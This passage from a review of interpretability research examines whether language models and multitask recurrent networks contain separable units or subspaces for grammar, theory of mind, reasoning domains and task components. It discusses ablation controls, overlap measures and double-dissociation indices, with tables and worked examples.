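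In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this gap from grammar. They used 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. In each of seven models, they selected the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. The selection was very reliable. When they repeated it separately on each half of the pairs, the two resulting sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% for two random sets.

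They then used half of the pairs to select units, set those units to zero and tested the models on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average loss was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B but only 0.8 in DeepSeek-7B. Losses were not significantly larger for phenomena with more reliable units (correlation 0.16). A unit's response can therefore be highly reproducible without indicating how much the model depends on that unit.

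Both studies removed 1% of the units from Mistral-7B and tested it on the same collection of sentence pairs. Removing the units selected for each phenomenon lowered the score by 12.7 points, while removing the general language units of AlKhamissi and colleagues lowered it by 21.6. This also suggests that the units that respond to a particular rule of grammar matter less for that rule than units selected by a much cruder contrast. The comparison is approximate because the two teams ran separate evaluations.

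Kryvosheieva and colleagues also report a mean ablation, which lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. They set all the selected units to the average over every unit in the model, rather than setting each unit to its own average. In five of the seven models this overall average is almost zero, so the test was nearly the same as zero ablation. It cannot show whether the model needs the units' varying responses or only a constant contribution from them.

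### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Localisers can also be used to test whether two capacities share units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no unit in any model that was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was selected for 52. Within most of the categories linguists had used to group the phenomena, the phenomena also shared few units. The clearest exceptions were three kinds of agreement: between determiner and noun ("these books"), between subject and verb ("the cats sleep"), and between a word such as "herself" and the person it refers to (anaphor agreement).

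| Average share of units in common | Same kind of agreement | Other kinds of agreement | Other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Anaphor | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Some of this overlap may come from a more general response to an unexpected word. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested for this by replacing a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. This overlap is somewhat less than that between different kinds of agreement, so they conclude that the agreement units respond mainly to syntax. But it is clearly more than the agreement units' overlap with other grammatical phenomena.

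Agreement units also overlap between languages. In Gemma, English agreement units overlapped with Russian ones by 10.0% on average and with Chinese ones by 2.2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject–verb agreement, with a correlation of 0.46. The highest overlap was 71.8%, between Serbo-Croatian and Czech.

The ablations add evidence that many of the selected units affect the phenomenon they were selected for. They do not yet show that the shared units cause different kinds of agreement to succeed or fail together, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that this needs further tests. One could remove only the units shared by determiner–noun and subject–verb agreement, then test the model on anaphor agreement and on equally difficult phenomena that don't involve agreement. If the model could no longer handle anaphor agreement but could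 still handle the other phenomena, the shared units would have a causal role specific to agreement.

### Beliefs and implied meaning

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) asks whether language models use shared machinery for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, which the paper calls functional integration. Pragmatic reasoning means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. In people, it partly relies on the same brain regions as theory of mind. The study tested whether units selected for one capacity affect the other.

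Across 48 models, scores on theory-of-mind tests had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on pragmatic tests, and predicted them better than two tests of general language ability did. This is compatible with models using the same mechanisms for both tasks, but larger and better-trained models might improve at each for separate reasons.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore built eight localisers from four groups of stories, with 100 stories in each condition instead of ten. One group had especially well-matched controls. In its stories, two players divide some money and a computer glitch changes the offer. The question then asks either what one player believes or how much money that player will receive. The story is identical in both conditions, so its content cannot explain why a unit responds differently to them.

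In each of 20 models, the study removed theory-of-mind units, up to 1% of all units, by setting them to zero. As a control, it removed the same number of units whose responses differed least between conditions, which avoids the problem with the bottom units of Jamaa and colleagues. On average, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on both theory-of-mind and pragmatic tests more than removing the control units did.

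The difference from the control was small, though. On the scale of the statistical analysis, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 compared with the intact model, but by only 0.06 compared with removing the control units. For pragmatic tests, the figures were 0.30 and 0.07. Removing the least selective units therefore lowered performance about three-quarters as much as removing the most selective ones.

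Tsvilodub and colleagues also predicted that the theory-of-mind units would matter more for pragmatic reasoning than for general language, but their results did not support this. The estimated difference was in the predicted direction, but its range of plausible values included zero. They found no credible fall in general language performance either, but they measured it with only two tests, so the estimate was imprecise.

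The localisers also gave inconsistent results. Only three of the eight selected units whose removal harmed both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning more than removing control units did, and for one of the three the difference was marginal. The three included the well-matched money games, but removing the units these games selected also harmed general language performance. They did not include the stories about communicative intentions, which are closest to pragmatics.

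In further tests on selected models, removing the theory-of-mind units had a similar effect on entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are as a text describes changes. This suggests that both kinds of test may depend on a general ability to keep track of details from earlier in the text, a simpler explanation for the shared units that resembles the one for Wu and colleagues' parameters. Tsvilodub and colleagues raise this possibility and call their evidence for integration suggestive. The shared units support a link between the two capacities, but that link need not involve reasoning about minds.

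### Tests outside the contrast

A localiser can identify units that respond differently to two kinds of input, and new examples of the same kinds can show that the difference is reliable. To show that the model uses those responses, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the units and comparing the effect with that of removing control units. The control units should come from the same layers and have activations of similar size, but respond similarly to both kinds of input. Otherwise, removing the selected units may do more harm only because they are more active or lie in a part of the network where any removal does more damage. Holding each selected unit at its own average activation would then show whether the model's performance depends on variation in their responses.

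Even a well-controlled ablation cannot show what the units are for if every test resembles the contrast used to select them. Researchers should also test the language units on equations and code, and the theory-of-mind units on stories about photographs and on entity tracking. They should also do the reverse, selecting units for entity tracking and measuring how much ablating them reduces theory-of-mind performance. Another option is to select units by their estimated effect on the model's answers, for example with attribution patching, rather than by their responses. This addresses causal importance more directly, but units with a large effect on one task may have an equally large effect on others, so they need the same tests.

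## Separate neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning

The best evidence for modules in language models comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Han, Andreas and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They selected neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answers, not by their responses, and then tested those neurons on dozens of other tasks. They report that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning rely on largely different neurons, much as these abilities rely on different networks in the human brain.

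### Two nearly identical sums

Of the 46 tasks, 8 test language, mostly grammar, and 20 test formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code. Another 9 test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and 9 test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The grouping follows what neuroscientists know about four brain networks, though Han and colleagues note that many of the tasks have never been tried on people in a brain scanner.

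Each task consists of pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues ran the model on both and used attribution patching to score every feed-forward neuron at the last token before the answer. For this pair, they measured the logit of 101, the right answer to the first sum, minus the logit of 102. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the first sum and 0.5 on the second, and raising it by 1 would increase this measure by 0.1. The neuron's score is then 1.5 × 0.1, or 0.15. A neuron with the same activation on both sums scores zero, even if that activation is high.

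For most tasks they added up each neuron's scores over about a thousand pairs, then kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals (1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest). They used only pairs where the model got both questions right, and only tasks where it did so at least 60% of the time. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

### How much the sets overlap

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The difference appeared in all six models.

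An overlap of 12.9% means that two sets of 1,000 neurons have about 230 in common, so most of the top neurons for one task are not among the top neurons for another task in the same domain. An overlap of 3.0% means they have about 60 in common, which is still far more than the one or so expected by chance.

Even two sets of neurons for the same task would not overlap completely. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recomputed circuits on resampled data and found that circuits for the same task overlapped by 56% on average. Overlap also depends on wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) tested subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Both results concern circuits of connections, so they are only a rough guide to overlap between sets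 of neurons. Repeating the selection on separate halves of each task's questions would show how far 12.9% is from the highest overlap the method can produce.

Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels. The groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. They had fixed the number of groups at four, so the result supports the boundaries between the domains but doesn't show that four is the natural number.

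### Swapping the activations

A high score is only an estimate of a neuron's effect, so Han and colleagues also intervened. They changed the activations of neurons selected for one task while the model did another. For example, they could select neurons using sums written in digits and test them on "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five". They would give the selected neurons the activations they have when the first number is two hundred and sixteen. If these neurons also carry information about sums written in words, the answer should move from 811 towards 911.

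Across all pairs of different tasks, the swap lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points within a domain and by 2.5 points across domains. The table gives the results for each domain.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
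| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The neurons for one domain serve as the control for another. This is a better control than random neurons because every set within a model has the same size and was selected in the same way. Language shows the clearest separation, and it holds in both directions, since swapping the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points.

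The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. Giving the four domains equal weight reduces the average to 19.1. Many of the formal tasks are also very similar. Eight of them are arithmetic tasks that differ only in whether they use two or three numbers, digits or words, and addition and subtraction or multiplication and division, so one would expect them to share neurons.

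The case for a separate social domain is much weaker. Swapping the social neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by 7.9 points, while swapping the other domains' neurons lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half as much. Neither comparison was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.074 for the effect of social neurons on tasks in other domains, and 0.146 for the effect of other neurons on social tasks). The test has limited power with nine tasks, which range from emotions to moral judgements and who is whose boss. In the only task about belief, the model must judge whether someone who sees a candle inside a bakery believes or doubts that it is there. The study therefore adds little to the earlier evidence about false beliefs.

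### Misleading the model or depriving it of information

Swapping activations could make neurons look irrelevant to other domains when they are not. A neuron selected for subject–verb agreement probably has almost the same activation on "86 + 15" as on "86 + 16". Swapping one value for the other then changes almost nothing, even if addition depends on that neuron.

Zero ablation avoids this problem. Han and colleagues used it in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and also tried mean ablation. Zeroing the neurons selected for one domain lowered performance in the other domains by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, which is good evidence that the other domains do not depend on those neurons. But both methods also did much less harm within the selected domain, as the next table shows.

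| Accuracy lost within domain (Qwen2.5-32B) | Swapped | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Han and colleagues expected this difference, because a swapped activation supplies evidence for the wrong answer, while the other two methods only remove evidence for the right one. The large losses therefore show that swapping these neurons' activations can push the model toward wrong answers on other tasks in the same domain, but not that the model needs these neurons for those tasks. Other neurons may carry the same information or compensate for the loss, and the neurons selected for one task only partly overlap with those that matter most for another.

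Removing one domain's neurons does little harm to performance in other domains, as expected if the neurons form modules. But the model still answers most questions in that domain without them, so it is less clear that they carry out the domain's computation.

### Shared wording and format

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words and prompts, so their neurons could overlap even without shared reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

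They first repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The model got both questions right on 77% of the language pairs but on fewer than 10% of the pairs in each reasoning domain. The reasoning scores were below chance because the model tended to give the same answer to both questions. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped more than tasks in different domains, but the effect was weak, and barely detectable without the language tasks.

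This shows that similar prompts do not produce the four domains in every network. However, the score depends on the difference between the two questions, and GPT-2 often failed to respond to that difference. A model that does respond to it might still use the same neurons for two tasks because they have the same format.

The other test measured directly how similar the prompts were. Clustering the tasks by their words, or by numerical representations of their meaning, matched the four domains much less well than clustering by neurons did. The best of these measures, a program called SBERT that represents whole sentences, scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neurons. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than SBERT's measure of their similarity would predict, by a statistically significant 0.14 standard deviations. Without adjusting for similarity, the gap was at least 0.68 on a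 roughly comparable scale in each large model, so similarity in meaning may account for much of the overlap. But the adjustment may remove too much, because two tasks about the physical world will resemble each other in meaning even if the model does use physical reasoning for both.

None of these measures isolates the effect of format. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social ones include two worked examples before the question. If format matters, the neurons used for these ten tasks should overlap with one another across the two domains more than with those used for tasks without worked examples. Han and colleagues' existing data could settle this. There is already some evidence against a format effect in arithmetic, since problems written in digits and in words use many of the same neurons.

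### What the scores leave out

The scores cover only feed-forward neurons at the last token, not attention heads. Some of the earlier cases suggested that many tasks share mechanisms for finding details in a passage. If attention heads find these details, all four domains could use exactly the same heads without affecting the measured overlap.

The scores also miss shared neurons whose activations stay nearly constant, such as those that produce massive activations. The measured overlap covers only the neurons that distinguish between two answers and leaves out others that the model needs to produce either answer.

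Which neurons score highly also depends on how the two questions differ. In three of the four logic tasks, the only change is from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?", so the premises and the conclusion that follows from them stay the same. The method will therefore favour neurons that help select the requested option over neurons that help derive the conclusion. Two of the physical tasks have the same problem. In one, the first question is whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and the second is which is harder.

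The separation also depends on selecting only the top 0.1% of neurons. With the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so the ratio fell from 4.3 to 1.4. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the overlap across domains must reflect neurons that tasks in different domains share. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping the top 5% also lowered scores in other domains by 16.6 points, compared with 43.0 within the domain.

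### Circuits for the form and the use of language

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied whole circuits in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* and found less support for separation. They compared formal tasks, which concern the form of language, with functional tasks, which use language for something else. (Han and colleagues' formal reasoning would count as functional here.) The formal tasks included subject–verb agreement and making plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included naming a country's capital and the indirect-object task from the study of GPT-2 small.

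They studied five models with two to eight billion parameters. For each task, they scored the connections between attention heads, feed-forward layers, the input and the output, then added the highest-scoring connections to the circuit until it recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. Their method averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), this helps because a single gradient underestimates a component's effect when the output is locally flat.

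The circuits were small, ranging on average from 0.7% of the connections for subject–verb agreement to 3% for a task about coloured objects. Hanna and colleagues compared them by overlap and also by cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. To measure it, they ran the model on task B but kept only task A's circuit working normally, while every other connection carried activations from the altered version of the question. If $m$ is the intact model's score, $m_\varnothing$ its score when all connections carry the altered activations, and $m_C$ its score with only the circuit working, the faithfulness is

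$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

The table gives the median for each kind of pair.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 15% | 11% |
| Both functional | 11% | 14% |
| One of each | 11% | 1% or 5%, depending on direction |

Clustering the tasks by overlap did not group the formal tasks together. It put agreement and invented plurals with a task about comparing years, and naming categories ("roses are a type of flower") with the task about coloured objects. Two near-identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, overlapped by 43%. Three tasks about tracking a described situation overlapped by 27% on average.

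Measured by faithfulness, all five formal tasks cluster together, separately from the functional ones. The result held whether Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or from single entries of the components' outputs. In the abstract of the final version, *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (2026), they conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every formal task needs all of them.

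The sharing is modest, because a faithfulness of 11% is low. Suppose the intact model favours the right answer by 4 logits, but favours the wrong answer by 4 when all connections carry the altered activations. With a circuit of 11% faithfulness, the model would still favour the wrong answer by about 3.1 logits. Formal circuits can partly support similar sets of tasks, but one usually can't replace another.

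Hanna and colleagues give more weight to faithfulness because it depends on how important the shared connections are, whereas overlap counts them all equally. They acknowledge that a circuit can also score well on faithfulness by leaving out connections that work against the right answer.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies found roughly similar overlap among language tasks, with an average of 9.9% of top neurons shared in one and a median of 15% of connections shared in the other. Their results for overlap between language tasks and other tasks differ more, at 1.0% in the neuron study and 11% in the connection study.

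The main reason is probably that the two studies count different amounts of the network. Han and colleagues compare only the neurons with the largest effects, while a circuit that recovers 85% of performance has to include many connections with smaller effects. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to the top 5%, the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap shrank to about the same ratio as in the circuit study. The two studies' functional tests also agree more closely. Whether the test swaps activations or runs one task's circuit on another, the results depend on how important the shared parts are, and both tests separate language from other tasks.

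Whether two tasks appear to use separate circuits also depends on the size of the units compared. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every feed-forward layer, so comparing whole layers would show no separation even if two tasks used different neurons within them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested both sizes of unit on six tasks in five models. With attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as units, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's, under the scoring method that Hanna and colleagues use. With single neurons as units, each task's accuracy fell far more when its own circuit was removed than when another task's was.

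But the same study found that the neurons in these circuits varied greatly from one question to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's single-question circuits typically made up only 3.9% of each circuit, compared with 88.6% for the larger units. Han and colleagues add up scores over all the questions in a task, so their set for addition may combine neurons that matter for different sums, rather than neurons that work together on every sum. Counting how many of the selected neurons score highly on a given question would distinguish these possibilities.

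Han and colleagues' models also had extra training to follow instructions, and their smallest is three times as large as Hanna and colleagues' largest. Separation might increase with size, and the comparison with GPT-2 is weak evidence that it does. Applying Han and colleagues' scoring to Hanna and colleagues' models, with the same tasks and the same share of neurons, would show whether size or method explains the difference in results.

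## Networks trained on many tasks: separation by neuron or by direction

Two tasks can look more or less separate in a network, depending partly on whether researchers compare neurons, whole layers or the connections between them. Even the neuron may be the wrong unit, because a network can separate two functions along different directions in its activity, each involving many neurons. Researchers have studied this most closely in small recurrent networks trained on simple laboratory tasks.

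### Twenty tasks in one network

A recurrent network receives its input over time and keeps a running state, which consists of one activation for each of its neurons, usually called units. Leaving out the random noise added in training, a common version updates its state $h$ at each time step by

$$h_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{old}} + \alpha f(R\,h_{\text{old}} + S\,u + b)$$

Here $u$ is the input, the matrices $R$ and $S$ and the list $b$ hold the trained weights, and $f$ is the activation function, the network's only non-linear operation. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, each time step keeps 80% of the old state and adds 20% of a newly calculated one.

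In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained networks of 256 such units on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with animals. In the Anti task, the network receives a direction and must output the opposite one. In the DM1 (decision-making) task, it receives two stimuli and must output the direction of the stronger one. A separate input indicates which task to perform.

To compare how units take part in different tasks, they calculated each unit's task variance, meaning how much its activation varies across the stimuli in one task. For tasks A and B, with variances $V_A$ and $V_B$, the fractional task variance is

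$$\mathrm{FTV} = \frac{V_A - V_B}{V_A + V_B}$$

A unit with a variance of 0.09 in Anti and 0.01 in DM1 scores 0.8. A unit that varies only in Anti scores 1, and one that varies only in DM1 scores −1. The measure does not capture constant activity, even if the task depends on it.

In the most closely examined network, the units fell into more than ten clusters. Silencing one cluster mainly harmed performance on the Anti task and its variants, and silencing another mainly harmed decisions about one type of stimulus. Activity in a third cluster varied during both ordinary decisions and decisions that required memory. The clusters therefore corresponded better to steps that several tasks share than to single tasks.

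Whether clusters formed depended mainly on the activation function. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, is always positive and has no upper limit, while tanh keeps every activation between −1 and 1. Among the networks that learned all the tasks, over 80% of those with softplus or a similar function formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with tanh cut off at zero, formed only two, the fewest the clustering method could return.

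A later paper, *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, reports similar clusters in networks trained on five choice tasks. Some neurons changed their activity in every task, and others in only one or two. The clustering method always returned at least two groups, so the pattern of activity within the clusters is better evidence of specialisation than the fact that clusters were found.

### Structure that does not line up with units

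Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, explained the clusters by reusable patterns of activity called dynamical motifs. For example, a network can remember a direction using a ring of states, one for each direction, where its activity stays in the same state after the stimulus ends. In networks trained on 15 tasks, several memory tasks used the same ring. Silencing a cluster involved in delayed responses reduced performance only on tasks with a delayed response.

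Far fewer units specialised in the tanh networks, but the task stages still formed similar groups, with stages that required the same kind of memory resembling one another. These groups matched those in other trained networks better than those in untrained ones. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that tanh networks also have clusters, but that these do not line up with single units. The comparison shows which stages resemble one another, but not whether a researcher could disrupt them separately. The lesions they describe were made in a softplus network.

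They explain the difference by arguing that functions interfere less if they use directions at right angles to each other. Two patterns of activity are at right angles if multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the products gives zero. If activations can't be negative, this favours separate units, because the sum is zero only when every product is zero, which means no unit is active in both patterns. If activations can be negative, two patterns can share units and still be at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do.

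Tanh cut off at zero tests this explanation, because its activations are never negative. Driscoll and colleagues report specialised units in networks with non-negative activations, whereas the 2019 study found few clusters in networks with this function. The results may be compatible, because Driscoll and colleagues measured how many task variances were close to zero and the 2019 study counted clusters. But the upper limit on activations may matter as well as their sign.

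### Two functions in two neurons

Suppose a network needs a quantity $a$ for one task and a quantity $b$ for another, and stores them in two neurons as

$$n_1 = a + b, \qquad n_2 = a - b$$

The rest of the network recovers $a$ as half the sum of the two activations and $b$ as half their difference. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the recovered values to 1 and −1, so both are wrong. Setting only the second to zero also makes both wrong. The two functions would therefore seem inseparable in a test of single neurons.

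But $a$ changes both neurons by the same amount, along the direction (1, 1), while $b$ changes them by opposite amounts, along (1, −1). Removing everything along the first direction leaves activations of 1 and −1, so the network recovers 0 for $a$ and the correct 1 for $b$. Removing everything along the second leaves 3 and 3, so the network loses $b$ but still recovers $a$ correctly. The two removals produce a double dissociation although neither neuron is specialised. The two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees is enough to find them.

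Rotating the axes does not always separate the quantities. If the neurons are $n_1 = a + b$ and $n_2 = b$, then $a$ acts along (1, 0) and $b$ along (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. Splitting the activity along any two perpendicular directions would disturb at least one quantity that should be spared. Axes along (1, 0) and (1, 1) separate the quantities perfectly.

However, slanted axes can separate almost any functions. If $b$ acted along (1, 0.01), nearly the same direction as $a$, the network could still recover $b$ by multiplying the second activation by 100, although this would also multiply any noise by 100. In 256 dimensions, two small sets of random directions can almost always be separated this way. A search that allows slanted axes is therefore informative only if it limits how far they can stretch the space, or if it fails when the functions are entangled.

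### Three searches and an index

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such directions in trained networks. Their method divides up activations, unlike methods that decompose the weights. It multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $Q$, so that the result splits into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

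The first two blocks are for tasks A and B, and the third, called the residual, holds everything else. The matrix can be one of three kinds. A permutation only reorders the units, so each unit goes into one block. An orthogonal matrix rotates the axes without changing lengths or angles. A general linear map can also stretch and slant the axes, but its condition number (the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest) is limited. Each kind includes the previous one as a special case, which gives three levels of modularity: unit-level, orthogonal and linear.

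Training adjusts $Q$ together with two simple readouts, one for each task, to minimise

$$E_A + E_B + \lambda P$$

where $E_A$ is the error in task A's answers when a readout computes them from $z_A$ alone, $E_B$ is the same for task B and $z_B$, and $P$ is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, that helps enforce the restrictions on $Q$. This rewards each block for containing enough information to do its own task. It doesn't penalise $z_A$ for containing information about task B as well, so the later removal tests something that the objective did not directly train.

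The test is not fully independent, though, because every 100 training rounds Saha and colleagues estimated how much removing each block would harm its own task, and at the end they kept the version of $Q$ with the best estimate.

For the test itself, they applied $Q$ at every time step, set one block to zero, converted the result back into unit activations and let the network continue. They used 500 held-out trials per task. Their double-dissociation index is

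$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\bigl(0,\; \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\bigr)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the intended losses, the accuracy each task loses when its own block is removed, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the collateral losses, the accuracy each task loses when the other task's block is removed. The index subtracts the larger collateral loss from the smaller intended loss, so a clean removal of one block cannot offset a bad removal of the other.

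The following results come from ten tanh networks trained on a separate task. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicates which to report.

| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the collateral losses are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The practical maximum is only about 0.37, because each question has two possible answers and a network reduced to guessing would lose about 37 points.

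Only the linear map separated motion from colour. Permutations and rotations gave an index close to zero at every block size tested, from 2 to 50 dimensions. Saha and colleagues also found the direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence and the direction that best predicted the strength of the colour evidence. These explained 77% and 76% of the variation, respectively, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

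### Anti and DM1

For their main experiment, Saha and colleagues used 11 of the laboratory tasks from 2019 and chose Anti and DM1 as a pair with no computation in common. Their softplus networks showed the familiar specialisation, with 74% of units scoring above 0.5 or below −0.5 on fractional task variance, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

| Double-dissociation index | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
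| Units ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

For the softplus permutation, the paper's text gives only the range for all four methods. Removing tanh units did cause damage, but the index is zero because the collateral damage outweighed the selective damage, and the index counts every negative result as zero. Even the more specialised units in a tanh network are evidently involved in both tasks.

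An answer counted as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the right direction, so guessing would be right about a fifth of the time. The intact networks scored above 95%, so a network reduced to guessing would have an index of around 0.75. The softplus networks came close to this value, and the linear map in the tanh networks reached a little over 60% of it.

For the tanh networks, the rotation result is more persuasive than the higher linear-map result, because a rotation cannot separate two nearly parallel directions by stretching the space. The increase from 0.08 to 0.37 is also much larger than the irregularities elsewhere in the table. In the softplus networks, the linear map scored 0.03 lower than the rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the search or the test must be imprecise by at least that much.

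The linear scores are probably somewhat too high. They are the best results that Saha and colleagues obtained across all the block sizes and condition-number limits they tried, and the best of many results is likely to be high partly by chance. Saha and colleagues also do not state how many networks the main figures come from.

### Could the search find a split anywhere?

Held-out trials rule out the possibility that $Q$ merely fits its training trials, but they can't show that the split reflects how the network is organised. A flexible search might find an equally good split in almost any network, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls.

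The most informative test repeated the search on pairs of tasks that share much of their computation. It paired DM1 with a version in which a delay separates the stimuli, and with a version in which the network must ignore a second type of stimulus. Even with the best linear settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 in the softplus networks or 0.002 in the tanh networks. If 256 dimensions offered enough room to separate any two tasks, these pairs should have separated too.

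They ran two further controls in the motion and colour networks. For each network, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the learned map but in random directions. They also trained maps on shuffled answers. The average index was 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for the maps trained on shuffled answers, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps.

These controls show that a successful split requires training on the real answers, but they are weaker evidence that it requires a particular organisation in the network. The random maps were not fitted, and shuffled answers have no relation to the network's activity that a search could find. Neither control tests what the search would do with real answers in a network whose training had not organised the two functions separately.

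Saha and colleagues do not report a comparison with an untrained network. A completely untrained network can't do the tasks, so removing a block would have nothing to impair. A usable control could leave the connections between units random and train only the output weights, which may be enough for simple tasks such as these. If the search found equally strong dissociations in that network, the separation would be due more to the size of the space than to training the recurrent connections.

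### Removing a constant or a computation

The blocks whose removal harms only Anti or only DM1 meet one condition for a module, which is that removing it does little harm to the other capacity tested. It is less clear whether they carry out the computation, because setting a block to zero also deletes any constant it contributes. The Anti block might only supply a constant that makes other parts of the network reverse the answer.

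The failed task pairs are some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that the blocks only captured signals that switch a task on. The network receives a separate signal for every task, so in that case DM1 should also have separated from its delayed version. But the failures don't rule out a setting specific to Anti. Holding the Anti block at its average over Anti trials, and copying its activations between trials with different directions, would help test for such a setting, as suggested for component 1 in the invented example.

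Removing the residual from the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so neither task depends only on its own block.

### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also searched for separate subspaces in pretrained image and language models. They tested these models by retrieval, which means finding an input's nearest neighbours within one subspace and counting how many share the relevant property. In the abstract, they write that content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate "under subspace ablation", but according to the methods section, they removed subspaces only from the recurrent networks. The "ablation" experiments in the appendix vary the method, for example by shuffling labels, and do not remove a subspace from an image or language model.

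The training set for the image map was 800 photographs, each redrawn in 800 artistic styles, and the test set was 100 new photographs in 100 new styles. The table gives results for one image model, Swin-Base. A value of 5 means the subspace trained for a property retrieves five times as many images sharing that property as the other subspace.

| Swin-Base | Permutation | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
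| Style | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Content | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

With shuffled labels, all the values were close to 1. ResNet image models showed little separation even with a linear map.

The results for language followed a similar pattern. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, the task was to find a sentence with the same structure as another. Using the semantic subspace instead of the syntactic one reduced success by 33% after a permutation, 85% after a rotation and 94% after a linear map. But a subspace may be able to pass this test without representing grammar, because the published examples of matching structure share small words in the same places. For example, a subspace that registered only "through", "their" and "when" could match "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" with "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting".

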